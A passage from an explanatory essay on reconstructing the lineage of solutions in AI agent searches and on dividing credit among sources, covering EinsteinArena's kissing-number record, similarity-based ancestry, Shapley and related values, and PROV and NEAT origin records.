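Removing references one at a time can miss a contribution that two of them share. If B and C both contained the small-box rule, removing either one would leave the rule in the prompt, and both could appear useless. Researchers would also have to remove them together. The test covers only the step that produced H, so it can't measure what E, the original source of the rule, contributed earlier in the search.

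The number of reruns is manageable when programs run quickly. A hybrid with four references would need 400 reruns: 80 with the full prompt and 80 with each reference removed in turn. That is about three times as many model calls as a typical EvoTrace run. Adding a replacement test for each reference would raise the total to 720. For a Kaggle task where every program trains a model for an hour, 400 reruns would take more than two weeks on one machine, so researchers would probably have to limit the test to the few hybrids that matter most.

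## EinsteinArena: ancestry reconstructed from resemblance

EvoTrace could include every prompt because each of its searches ran inside one system. EinsteinArena is a public website where AI agents work on open mathematical problems. Different people run their own agents on their own computers, so nobody has a full log of what each agent read. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) therefore reconstructs the ancestry of solutions afterwards, by measuring how closely each one resembles earlier ones.

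Bianchi and colleagues at Together AI (a cloud-computing company) and Stanford University launched EinsteinArena in March 2026. Each problem has a leaderboard, a discussion board and an evaluator that agents can download. Agents can also download one another's best solutions and improve them. They can take part without disclosing who runs them. By May 2026, agents on the site had beaten the best known results on 11 problems.

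### From 593 spheres to 604

The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 12 in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions the exact number is unknown, so mathematicians look for arrangements that raise the lower bound. The bound stood at 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022 and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025.

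EinsteinArena asked for 594 spheres and gave each attempt a penalty for overlap:

$$C=\sum_{i<j}\max\left(0,\;2-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the centre of sphere $i$. Every sphere has radius 1, so two of them overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. A penalty of zero means the arrangement is valid.

| Step | Who took it | Penalty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An arrangement that several agents then refined | Gradient | 0.156 |
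| A different arrangement, still with small overlaps | alpha_omega_agents | 0.0119 |
| Gradual refinement of that arrangement | Several agents, including alpha_omega_agents, CHRONOS and JSAgent | About $10^{-10}$ |
| A new objective | KawaiiCorgi | About $10^{-50}$ |
| Rounding to exact values | KawaiiCorgi | 0 |

The starting construction for the record came from alpha_omega_agents. KawaiiCorgi then stopped minimising the site's penalty directly and minimised a sum of squares instead:

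$$\sum\left(c_i\cdot c_j-2\right)^2$$

For two centres at distance 2 from the origin, an inner product of 2 means that the spheres just touch. (The paper's formula covers all pairs, but the agent must have applied it only to pairs that touch or nearly touch, because 594 spheres can't all touch one another.) A linear approximation turned this into a standard least-squares problem, which existing software solves very accurately. Most of the resulting inner products were extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1, so KawaiiCorgi rounded them and obtained an exact arrangement.

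The rounding may have contributed more to the later arrangements than to establishing 594. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres, explains that a loss below $10^{-20}$ was small enough to prove that an exact solution existed. If the same argument works here, KawaiiCorgi's new objective had already established 594. But rounding also revealed the arrangement's structure. Bianchi and colleagues had agents apply the same techniques to larger numbers, and they reached 600 fairly easily. One agent then found that every arrangement from 594 to 600 contained the same 496 spheres. It kept those and added 108 others whose coordinates involve $\sqrt{2}$, making 604, so the common core is about 82% of the final arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues do not name this agent.

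Even the organisers' own accounts differ about who did what. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), a blog post from two days after the 604 result, credits the rounding to "multiple agents" and does not include KawaiiCorgi among the nine agents it thanks by name. A later paper, *Structure of kissing arrangements in ${\mathbb R}^{12}$* (2026), attributes the record to the AlphaEvolve and EinsteinArena "systems" without mentioning any agent.

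### Choosing a parent by similarity

Bianchi and colleagues described each kissing-number submission with 140 numbers. Of these, 66 summarise the angles between pairs of spheres and 14 summarise the table of all inner products. Another 33 describe the coordinates, such as how close they are to whole numbers, and 27 depend partly on the order in which the submission lists the spheres. After putting the 140 numbers on comparable scales, they calculated the distance $d$ between each pair of submissions and converted it to a similarity score:

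$$s=\exp\left(-\frac{d}{d_{\text{median}}}\right)$$

Identical submissions score 1, and a pair at the median distance scores 0.37.

An earlier submission can be the parent if its similarity score is at least 0.42 and it comes from the same agent, or at least 0.48 and it comes from a different one. The candidate with the highest score becomes the parent. A submission with no candidates counts as a root, with no ancestors. Bianchi and colleagues set the 0.48 cutoff by hand. They chose that value because lower scores between different agents generally seemed to reflect only that both were working on the same problem.

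These cutoffs are not very strict. A score of 0.42 corresponds to 87% of the median distance, and 0.48 corresponds to 73%. Half of all pairs are closer than the median, so many unrelated pairs could pass, depending on how the distances are spread.

The similarity score for two submissions also depends on all the other submissions. Suppose two agents' submissions are 8 units apart and the median distance is 10. Their similarity is 0.45, so neither can be the other's parent. If several unusual submissions then raise the median to 12, the similarity becomes 0.51 and the later submission gets a parent, although neither solution has changed.

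The two cutoffs favour an agent's own work. If an agent's previous submission scores 0.43 and a rival's scores 0.47, the agent's own becomes the parent. This is reasonable in most cases, since agents usually refine their own solutions, but it would hide some borrowing. The rule also assumes that different agents are independent, which the site can't guarantee without knowing who runs them.

### Hybrids and borrowed techniques

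The reconstructed ancestry allows only one parent per submission, so it can't represent a hybrid. Suppose an agent combines 300 spheres from one solution with 294 from another, and the result has a similarity of 0.61 to the first and 0.58 to the second. Both sources pass the cutoff, but only the first appears in the lineage.

Keeping every candidate above the cutoff would not solve this. Bianchi and colleagues point out that most submissions are near-duplicates or small refinements of the same arrangement. If an agent copied the last of ten such refinements, all ten could pass the cutoff and be listed as sources, even though the agent used only one. A better method would look for a second source that accounts for the part of the solution missing from the first.

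Techniques are harder to trace than solutions. The kissing-number entry on Project Forty2, the website about the CHRONOS agent, describes how CHRONOS retook first place earlier in the contest. CHRONOS took an improved solution from a rival called AIKolmogorov and improved it 11,491 more times with its own technique, which makes changes as small as $10^{-8}$. The same page reports that competing agents adopted the technique. If a rival used it on its own arrangement, the result would resemble that rival's previous solution, so the lineage would show no connection with CHRONOS.

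The same thing probably happened on a second problem, which asks for a function that maximises a ratio. Several agents reported better results from Dinkelbach's method, which replaces the ratio with a series of easier problems. Bianchi and colleagues compared these submissions using 823 numbers, all of which describe the submitted function or its score, not how the agent found it. The numbers also don't show whether people helped. Together AI writes that a student worked with ClaudeExplorer on this problem, "giving suggestions and advice".

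Resemblance is least informative about the biggest steps. The alpha_omega_agents arrangement mattered because it differed from earlier ones, so similarity reveals little about its origin. A written idea could have contributed. Project Forty2 reports that CHRONOS published an analysis of a lattice, or regular grid of points, called D11+, and the 496 spheres in the final arrangement belong to the closely related lattice D11. The analysis probably came before the breakthrough, because the page lists CHRONOS in first place with a penalty of 0.1861, well above the later scores. There is no evidence that alpha_omega_agents used the analysis, but the 140 numbers couldn't show whether it did.

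### Copying or independent discovery

Two agents can submit similar solutions without either having copied the other, especially if a problem has only one best answer. In eight dimensions, the best kissing arrangement has 240 spheres and is unique apart from rotations and reflections, so any two agents that found it would have the same geometry. Resemblance is better evidence of copying when a problem has many equally good answers. For example, *Structure of kissing arrangements in ${\mathbb R}^{12}$* mentions at least 1,579 different arrangements in 12 dimensions that match the best known result, and describes a continuous family of new ones.

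Dimension 11 also has more than one arrangement of 604 spheres. In August 2026, Chung, Du and Wesley reported new arrangements found by agents in the Station, a simulated research community. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted on Hacker News, they released all the agents' raw dialogues. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) explains that these agents publish papers for one another and build on each other's findings. Searching the dialogues and papers for EinsteinArena's result would be a much more informative way to check whether the Station's agents had started from it than computing a similarity score.

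The order in which EinsteinArena submissions list their spheres is a good clue to copying, but the score underuses it. An agent that copies a file will normally keep the order, whereas two agents that find the same arrangement separately have no reason to list its 594 spheres in the same order. If two submissions list matching spheres in the same order throughout, copying is almost certain. Bianchi and colleagues' 27 order-sensitive numbers capture some of this, but the score mixes them with 113 others.

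Resemblance can reveal ancestry only if agents don't disguise their copies. An agent could shuffle the spheres and rotate the whole arrangement, which would leave the 80 numbers about angles and inner products unchanged but change many of the other 60. The copy would then look less like its source even though the two were geometrically identical.

Matching order also can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. Suppose agents B and C both download a rough solution from A and refine it towards the same exact arrangement. If C submits last, its solution may be closer to B's than to A's, so the method would identify B as C's parent. This could easily have happened after the breakthrough, when several agents were refining one arrangement at the same time. Their submissions all kept the same 17,088 critical pairs of spheres, out of 176,121 possible pairs. That is strong evidence that they came from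 the alpha_omega_agents arrangement, much stronger than a score above 0.48, but it doesn't show which agent built on which intermediate version.

### Missing attempts and discussion threads

EinsteinArena stores a submission only if it improves on the agent's previous best score. Suppose an agent whose best penalty is 0.15 submits a new arrangement with a penalty of 0.20, then later refines it to 0.01. The database would contain the first and third solutions but not the second, from which the third was developed. The third might then appear as a root or under the wrong parent. Storing every submission would only partly help, because agents can run the evaluator on their own computers and never submit their failures.

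The discussion threads can fill some of these gaps, since agents use them to describe failed attempts, ask questions and explain techniques. When an agent borrows an idea, a dated post is much better evidence than resemblance. If one agent describes a method, another replies that it will try it, and the second agent's score then improves, the method plausibly contributed to the improvement. But an agent can use an idea from a post without replying to it or mentioning it, and the threads then can't prove that the agent read the post. If the site logged which agent opened each thread and downloaded each solution, the log would show what each agent could have drawn on, except for anything it read without identifying itself.

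Bianchi and colleagues analysed the threads by topic but did not use them to check the lineages. They had GPT-5.5 suggest categories, then sorted the posts with fixed keyword rules. For the kissing number, the largest category (34% of posts) was about finding hidden structure in the arrangements. This fits the importance of structure in reaching 604, but it doesn't link any post to a later solution. One category includes posts that credit contributors, so searching for posts that name another agent would be a natural way to start checking the lineages.

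### Declared sources and the leaderboard

The simplest improvement would be to ask each agent, when it submits, to list the solutions and posts it used. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names the earlier work used by its AI system, Qiushi Engine, which raised the lower bound in 19 dimensions. In dimension 27, the system started from an arrangement of 201,566 spheres by a GitHub contributor called Lindow and reached 201,567. Without that attribution, a reader could easily overestimate how much of the arrangement was new.

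In dimension 32, the previous record relied on a list of 1,671 binary codewords, but Qiushi Engine's search began with a different list of 1,667. Someone guessing the source from the record table would probably have wrongly chosen the longer list.

EinsteinArena's leaderboard gives agents a reason to leave sources out. It ranks agents by score, so an agent that makes the last small improvement to a rival's solution gets first place. Naming the rival would make the achievement look smaller, and naming a useful technique would help competitors. Bianchi and colleagues recognise this tension between competing and sharing but don't measure whether it affects what agents disclose. No one has shown that an EinsteinArena agent concealed a source, and Project Forty2 names AIKolmogorov's solution as the starting point for CHRONOS.

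Competition can also encourage entrants to exaggerate how much others borrowed from them. The claim that rivals adopted CHRONOS's technique comes from a page that promotes CHRONOS and doesn't name the rivals. A good declaration would therefore identify a particular submission or post, so that others could check that it existed at the time and contained the borrowed material.

The similarity score would be more useful as a check on these declarations than as a replacement for them. If an agent submitted a solution that closely matched a rival's without citing it, the site could prompt the agent to explain. EinsteinArena could also reduce the incentive to omit sources by showing contributors alongside the winner, though it would need a rule for sharing credit among them.

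### Testing the reconstruction

Bianchi and colleagues do not report testing their lineages against known parents, and no later study appears to have done so. Such a test would be fairly easy with EvoTrace's stored parent links. Researchers could run the programs for a geometric problem, hide the links, apply the similarity method to the solutions and see how often it found the right parent. They should report both the share of named parents that were correct and the share of real parents that were found. If the method named parents for 150 of 200 solutions and got 90 right, those figures would be 60% and 45%. Raising the similarity cutoff would usually improve the first figure and worsen the second, so comparing them at different cutoffs would also be a better way to choose one than judging by eye.

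Researchers could test for false claims of copying with two runs on the same problem that never shared any solutions. They could mix the two sets of solutions as though they came from competing agents, then count the links that the method draws between the runs, all of which must be wrong. They could also rotate copies of known solutions or change the order of the spheres, to see how easily an agent could avoid detection.

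Even a perfect lineage wouldn't show that sharing solutions was necessary for the record. James Zou, an EinsteinArena researcher, argued in a talk that no agent could have reached 604 alone. AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026), a written account of the talk, notes that the talk included no controlled comparison separating the effect of collaboration from the amount of computation. *CORAL* (2026) made such a comparison in a different system, where four agents with a shared memory found solutions that a single agent missed even with four times as much computation. That makes Zou's explanation more plausible, but sharing doesn't always help. On another EinsteinArena problem, more than ten agents submitted 22 solutions and opened 37 discussion threads, but as of April 2026 none had beaten the result from Together AI's own agents.

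## One hybrid, several ways to divide the credit

Even a complete and accurate record of a hybrid's ancestry doesn't settle how much of its score to credit to each source. Suppose a search starts from a base program that scores 60. One branch adds idea A and reaches 66, and another adds idea B and reaches 62. The model is then given both programs in one prompt and adds B to the program that has A. The hybrid scores 75.

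The hybrid beats the base by 15 points, but the separate gains are only 6 and 2. The other 7 points appear only when the program contains both ideas. Five rules give five different answers:

| Rule | Credit for A | Credit for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the primary parent | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Reward everything in the prompt equally | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Follow the order of first appearance (A, then B) | 6 | 9 | 15 |
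| Remove one idea at a time | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Shapley value | 9.5 | 5.5 | 15 |

### Why the simple rules disagree

The primary-parent rule, which MLEvolve follows, gives all 15 points to A's branch because the model happened to edit A's program. If the model had added A to B's program instead, the final code could have been identical, but B's branch would have received all the points.

Equal division doesn't depend on that choice, but it does depend on how many programs were in the prompt. A third program that contributed nothing would receive 5 points and reduce A and B to 5 each. BALLAD avoids this dilution because it doesn't split the reward.

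The first appearance of an idea shows which node to credit, but not how much credit to give. One natural option is to credit each idea with the points it adds to the ideas found before it. If A came first, A gets 6 and B gets 9. If B came first, B gets 2 and A gets 13. The later idea gets all 7 points that come from combining the two, so A would get less than half as much credit for being discovered first, even though the rule is meant to reward originality.

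Leave-one-out removes one idea at a time from the finished hybrid. Without A, the score falls from 75 to 62, a loss of 13 points. Without B, it falls to 66, a loss of 9. The losses add up to more than the 15-point gain because both include the same 7 points. Each loss correctly measures how much the hybrid would lose without that idea, but the two losses are not shares of the gain.

A search can also record the gain without dividing it between A and B. Lin and colleagues' system logs how much each program's score differs from its parent's and from the original program's. Here, the log would show that adding B raised the parent's score by 9, and that A and B together raised the original program's score by 15. This requires no extra runs.

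### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group earns together. An idea's credit is the rise in score when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the ideas one at a time. A adds 6 points if it is added first and 13 if it is added second, so its credit is 9.5. B adds 2 or 9, so its credit is 5.5. Each idea's credit equals its separate gain plus half of the 7 points that need both.

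For $n$ ideas, the share of idea $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all ideas, and $v(S)$ is the gain over the base from the ideas in $S$. The bracketed term is the gain from adding idea $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the ideas in $S$ come before $i$.

Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 and showed that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

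- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gain.
- **Symmetry:** two ideas that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- **Null player:** an idea that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two separate scores, such as results on two test sets, an idea's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

These conditions concern only the scores, so they require an equal split of the 7 shared points even if A is a new invention and B is a textbook method. A share can be negative if an idea usually lowers the score.

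The division of credit also depends on which score the evaluator measures. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model behind one agent at a time in a team of medical agents. Replacing the "Specialist" agent's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but produced the largest improvement in the team's ethics score. A hybrid program that gains speed but loses accuracy would need a separate division of credit for each measure, or an agreed way to combine the measures.

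### When two branches find the same idea

Suppose a third branch, C, independently found the same idea as A, and all three programs are in the prompt. Having the idea twice adds nothing, so A and C together still score 66, and all three together score 75.

Removing either A's or C's program leaves the idea available from the other, so leave-one-out gives A and C no credit. B still gets 9 points, and the remaining 6 go uncredited. Deleting the idea from the hybrid's code would still lower its score by 13 points, so researchers need to log whether they removed a source or an idea.

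Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, raised the same objection in studies of competing algorithms, where leave-one-out can hide the fact that at least one member of a group of similar algorithms is essential. Lu and colleagues found the problem in teams of AI agents too. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value usually ranked agents similarly, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on how an agent was altered. On a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

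The Shapley value gives A and C about 4.17 each and B about 6.67. A and C get equal credit because each arrives before the other in half of the orders. This result contradicts the claim in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit under the Shapley value.

B's share has risen from 5.5 to 6.67, although neither B nor the hybrid has changed. B adds 2 if it arrives before every copy of the other idea, and 9 otherwise. B comes first in half of the orders when there is one copy, but in only a third when there are two. As the number of copies grows, B's share approaches 9.

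Whether this is right depends on the purpose of the credit. If the researchers want to know which branch would be the worst to lose, B deserves more, because it is now the only branch whose idea appears nowhere else. But if they want to explain why the hybrid scores 75, the credit should not change just because two branches contain the same idea. Searches also store many near-copies, so B's credit could depend on how many the database keeps.

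Duplicates can also reduce another idea's share. Suppose A and B overlap, so that A alone adds 10, B alone adds 8 and together they add 15. B's share is 6.5 with one copy of A and 6 with two. An agent could therefore gain credit by submitting its idea twice under different names.

For a historical account, it makes more sense to divide the gain between ideas first and then between the branches that supplied each idea. A and C would share 9.5 points, getting 4.75 each, and B would keep 5.5. This is the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that treats related contributors as a group, and Lu and colleagues tested it too. Someone must first decide whether A and C supplied the same idea, which is easy for identical code but much harder for two functions that do similar things in different ways.

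### Which orders to count

The ordinary Shapley value averages over all orders, including some that could not have happened. For example, if C had copied its idea from A, C could not have come before A. In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern defined a version for such cases that allows a combination only if it contains everything its members depend on. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) explains that this version averages over only the feasible orders.

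*Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) uses a time-based version of the Shapley value to credit the algorithms that first advanced a field. It groups algorithms by date and adds all those from an earlier period before any from a later one. For Quicksort, a method of sorting lists, the newest version, from 2009, ranked first under the ordinary Shapley value, but a 1961 version ranked first under the time-based one because it improved most on what already existed.

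These choices matter a great deal in the three-branch example:

| Orders counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4.17 | 6.67 | 4.17 |
| Only those that keep A and C together | 4.75 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Only those with A before C | 8.33 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Only those with A and B before C | 9.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Only the exact order A, B, C | 6 | 9 | 0 |

In the third row, C gets nothing but still affects the split between A and B. Because A must come before C, A also comes before B in two of the three allowed orders. Putting A and B in an earlier period than C removes this effect. But if every step is its own period, only one order remains, and the result is the same as crediting ideas by first appearance.

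An order-based rule therefore needs a criterion for when an order is impossible. Dates show only which idea came first, and reference edges show only that an agent had seen an earlier idea, so treating every edge as a dependency would rule out orders that were possible.

There are two ways to handle a dependency even when it is certain. Suppose B is a refinement of A's code and cannot work alone. Faigle and Kern's version allows only the order A, then B, which gives A 6 and B 9. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system that improves teams of trading agents, instead keeps every order and gives impossible combinations a value of zero. B alone is then worth nothing, so A gets 10.5 and B gets 4.5. The first method credits B with everything it added to A's code, while the second gives A part of that credit for making B possible.

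*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), a study of agents that write programs for graphics chips, assigns credit to the parts of a prompt without considering their order. It uses the Banzhaf value, which gives every combination equal weight, because the model sees all the parts at once. A model also sees all the references in a prompt at once. But the Banzhaf value gives A and C 4.75 each and B 7.25, which adds up to 16.75 rather than the gain of 15, so it is suitable for comparing sources but not for dividing the gain.

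### Credit as an incentive

If credit is also a reward, it can change what contributors choose to make. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study a creator who can reach the same kind of result in several ways, each using different earlier work. They ask whether dividing credit fairly can encourage the creator to choose the most valuable version.

Suppose an agent can write a program worth 1 point using only its own idea, or one worth 100 points that relies entirely on someone else's idea. The Shapley value gives the agent 1 point of credit for the first program and none for the second, so an agent that wants credit will write the worse program.

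Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this problem is not specific to the Shapley value. It affects every rule that satisfies three conditions:

- The rule distributes the whole value.
- It gives nothing to people who could not have contributed to any version.
- It gives no extra credit for overlapping contributions when it considers them together.

The third condition is weaker than additivity, so the result also covers the Shapley value and time-based versions. The creator's preferred choice can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

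The proof has two steps. First, any rule that satisfies the first and third conditions must ignore versions that the creator could have made but didn't. Second, as the example shows, such a rule can't always reward the best choice if it also gives nothing to non-contributors.

Dropping the third condition solves the problem. One rule splits the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to any version. The agent would then get half of 1 point or half of 100, so it would choose the better program. But people would get credit for work the creator didn't use, and a tiny contribution would earn as much as a large one. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to a list of citations, which includes relevant work without weighing it.

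The first step of the proof also affects branch C's share. If the hybrid copied the idea from A, and C was only another place where the model could have found it, C gets nothing and the Shapley values return to 9.5 for A and 5.5 for B. The earlier figure of 4.17 for C applies if C counts as an available source for this hybrid. The theorem allows either description, so someone has to choose one before calculating the shares.

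The incentive problem doesn't arise in BALLAD, because its models don't choose programs to earn credit. It could arise on a public leaderboard, or if developers trained agents on their Shapley shares, as Yang and colleagues propose.

### The cost of testing combinations

In the two-idea example, the Shapley value requires no extra runs because the search has already scored all four programs. Real branches usually differ from a common base by more than one idea, so researchers would have to build most of the combinations themselves.

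With $n$ sources there are $2^n$ combinations, including the empty one, so four sources give 16, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. If each combination is a fixed program with a reliable evaluator, one run of each may be enough. If researchers instead replay the prompt 80 times for each combination, four sources would take 1,280 reruns, compared with 400 for leave-one-out.

Repeated runs matter because small errors can change the ranking. In the two-idea case, A's and B's shares differ by 4 points, the difference between 66 and 62. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3, an estimate of that difference from one run of each program has a standard error of 4.2. Ten runs of each reduce the standard error to 1.3.

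Kotthoff and colleagues could calculate their results in seconds because they studied collections of separate algorithms and could use existing timings of each one instead of writing a new program for every combination. With a hybrid, someone has to connect the ideas in code, and clumsy code could make a good combination look bad. Some combinations may not run at all. Lu and colleagues warn that scoring these as zero confuses an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

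Knowing which parts depend on each other can reduce the work. For their seven-agent trading team, Xia and colleagues skip combinations of agents that can't produce a decision and reuse outputs that don't change. This cut language model calls by more than 80%. It would help less with a hybrid whose ideas are all independent.

Researchers can also sample random orders of adding the sources and average the results. With twenty sources, 200 orders require scoring at most about 3,800 combinations instead of more than a million. With ten sources, 200 orders could require up to 1,800 scores, more than the 1,024 needed to test every combination, so sampling saves work only if researchers use fewer orders.

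A sampled share has error from both noise in the scores and the choice of orders. In the original example, A adds either 6 or 13, so an average over 100 random orders would have a standard error of 0.35 even with noise-free scores. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. A small sample can also miss an idea's contribution completely. If one of ten ideas adds 20 points only when the other nine are present, its true share is 2, but ten random orders would give it zero about 35% of the time.

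*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) reduces the noise by replacing part of each simulated outcome with a learned prediction, which risks bias if the prediction is wrong. The method divides credit among an agent's actions and aims to separate skill from luck. For example, if a coin flip determines the reward regardless of the agent's last action, that action gets no credit.

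The same distinction applies to the hybrid. Suppose rerunning its prompt produces programs that score 71 on average. The finished code still scores 15 points above the base, but showing the model those sources raises the expected score by only 11. The other 4 points came from an unusually good draft, so dividing all 15 among the sources would overstate the benefit of showing them again.

If researchers only need to find the most important source, leave-one-out may be enough. In Lu and colleagues' tests, methods that test many combinations used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. Changing the agents that leave-one-out ranked highest led to results similar to those from changing the other methods' top-ranked agents. However, the teams had at most six agents, and leave-one-out would still fail when ideas are duplicated.

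### Estimating credit from one run

Lu and colleagues found that asking a language model to predict the missing scores was unreliable, though it would take much less compute. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, a model's predictions of how a team would perform without certain agents disagreed with the actual results in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of these errors, the model predicted that the team would succeed when it failed.

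Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also use a language model, but ask it to analyse a single finished run. Their method suits answers that a judge marks against a list of separate criteria. For each criterion that the answer meets, the model traces the relevant statement back through the agents' messages and works out which groups of agents provided enough support for it. A formula then converts these groups into Shapley shares.

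In one of the paper's medical examples, a correct diagnosis earns 10 points. Agents 1 and 2 reach it together, while agent 3 reaches it alone from the original notes. Agents 1 and 2 therefore get 1.67 points each, and agent 3 gets 6.67. The method also removes unnecessary steps, so an agent that only rephrases evidence already supporting the conclusion gets nothing.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. The agreement figures below measure how closely each method's ranking of agents matched the exact ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical. They also ran a smaller comparison with four agents.

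| Method | Agreement, three agents | Calls per question | Agreement, four agents | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1 | 95.9 | 1 | 207.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 54.8 | 0.443 | 69.0 |
| One overall judgement by a model | 0.479 | 13.7 | 0.499 | 13.8 |
| Semantic method | 0.814 | 13.7 | 0.665 | 13.8 |

The semantic method cut the number of calls by 85.7% with three agents and 93.3% with four, and it was the most accurate of the methods that reduce calls. But its ranking matched the exact one less closely with four agents, where reducing calls matters more.

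The test was also fairly easy. The agents worked separately, so their answers couldn't change one another. Jiang and colleagues also left out criteria on which the judge was inconsistent. In a sample of 206 criteria, the judge's three votes were split for at least one combination of agents on 22% of them.

One of the method's recurring errors was missing an alternative source. In one case, two agents both identified a likely skin infection, but the method gave the first 7 points and the second 0, when the true shares were 3.5 each. A and C likewise found the same idea, so the method could easily miss C.

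Jiang and colleagues also checked 160 of the links that the model had found between earlier and later statements. They reran the agent that had made each later statement, with and without the supporting material. The statement appeared in about 96% of the reruns with the material and 2% of those without it. This is strong evidence that most of the links were real, but it doesn't show how many links the model missed.

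In more complex teams, they compared each agent's share with the damage caused by putting errors into its output. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for medium and severe errors and 0.61 for mild ones. Some agents contributed little content but could still ruin the result because of their position in the team.

This method would be hard to apply to a hybrid program because the evaluator usually returns one number instead of a list of criteria. A model could detect both A and B in the code, but it couldn't tell from that how much each idea adds alone. If the model treated the 15-point gain as one result that needed both ideas, it would credit each with 7.5 points. To get 9.5 and 5.5, it would also need the scores for A and B alone, 66 and 62.

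## What an origin record should contain

Dividing credit by any rule requires a reliable list of sources. NEAT, a 2002 method for evolving small neural networks, used little computation to track where each part came from. It gave every new part of a network a permanent number, so matching numbers showed which parts of two networks had the same origin.

### Permanent numbers for genes

In NEAT, a gene describes one connection in a network. It lists the two units it joins, its weight, whether it is active, and its innovation number. Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced these numbers in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* to solve a problem with crossover. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders. If one lists its units as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A, swapping parts by position can produce C, B, C, which has lost A.

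NEAT numbers genes from a single counter that lasts the whole run. When a mutation adds a connection, the new gene takes the next number, and every descendant that inherits the gene keeps that number. At crossover, the software lines up the genes with matching numbers and picks one from each pair at random. The child also inherits the genes that only the fitter parent has, but not those that only the other parent has. Suppose the fitter parent has genes 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the other has 1, 2 and 4. The child gets genes 1, 2, 3 and 5, and its weights for genes 1 and 2 may come from either parent.

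NEAT's innovation number identifies a gene's origin, but it doesn't show which parent supplied the child's copy when both had one. The software selects that parent, so it could easily log which one it used. If the same connection appears independently twice in one generation, NEAT gives both copies the same number. This helps crossover, but a historical record would need to keep the two discoveries separate.

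The numbers work because genes are discrete and the software copies them. A language model instead reads several programs and writes new text, so it can carry over an idea while changing every line. In the first bird-call hybrid, MLEvolve's model replaced one loss function with another and named "Reference Solution A" as the source. The new function could have differed from the original in its variable names, layout and constants, and no simple rule would decide whether it was still the same gene. A number in a comment beside the function wouldn't solve this, because the model could drop the comment or keep it after replacing the function.

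PACE's stricter rule, which treats any changed code as a new function, split the records of two nearly identical pieces. An origin record should instead give permanent identifiers only to exact versions of files, and record any judgement that two versions contain the same idea as a separate entry. The usual identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so even a small change to the file gives a different hash.

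### Use, generation and derivation

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for origin records called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes three types of thing. An entity is something like a file, a painting or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. In an automated search, each program is an entity, each call to a language model is an activity, and the search software is an agent.

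The table illustrates PROV's three main relations with the packing hybrid H. The prompt for H contained programs A, B, C and D, but H inherited nothing from D.

| Relation | Meaning | Packing example |
|---|---|---|
| "Used" | An activity began to make use of an entity | The model call used A, B, C and D |
| "Was generated by" | An activity finished producing a new entity | H was generated by the model call |
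| "Was derived from" | An entity is a transformation or update of an earlier one, or builds on it | H was derived from A, B and C |

The model call used D and generated H, but that doesn't mean H was derived from D. *PROV-DM* states that a chain of use and generation is "necessary" for derivation but "not sufficient". Its example is an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting isn't derived from that paint. A log of the prompt can establish that the model call used D, but someone has to examine the code to establish that H was derived from it.

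W3C also published rules for drawing conclusions from PROV records. If a record states that H was derived from C in a particular model call, software can infer that the call used C and generated H, but no rule allows it to infer that H was derived from C just because a call used C and generated H.

The rules don't let software infer an indirect derivation from a chain of direct ones either. In the packing example, C copied its small-box rule from an early program, E, and H copied the rule from C, so H contains material from E. If H had copied only something new in C, it would contain nothing from E. A lineage graph would show the same path from E to C to H in both cases.

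PROV doesn't specify how to establish a derivation. One system might compare the files before recording that H was derived from C, while another might rely on the model's output. PROV's bundle feature lets a record describe where its own statements came from. A search system could keep derivations taken from the model's output in one bundle and the results of file comparisons in another.

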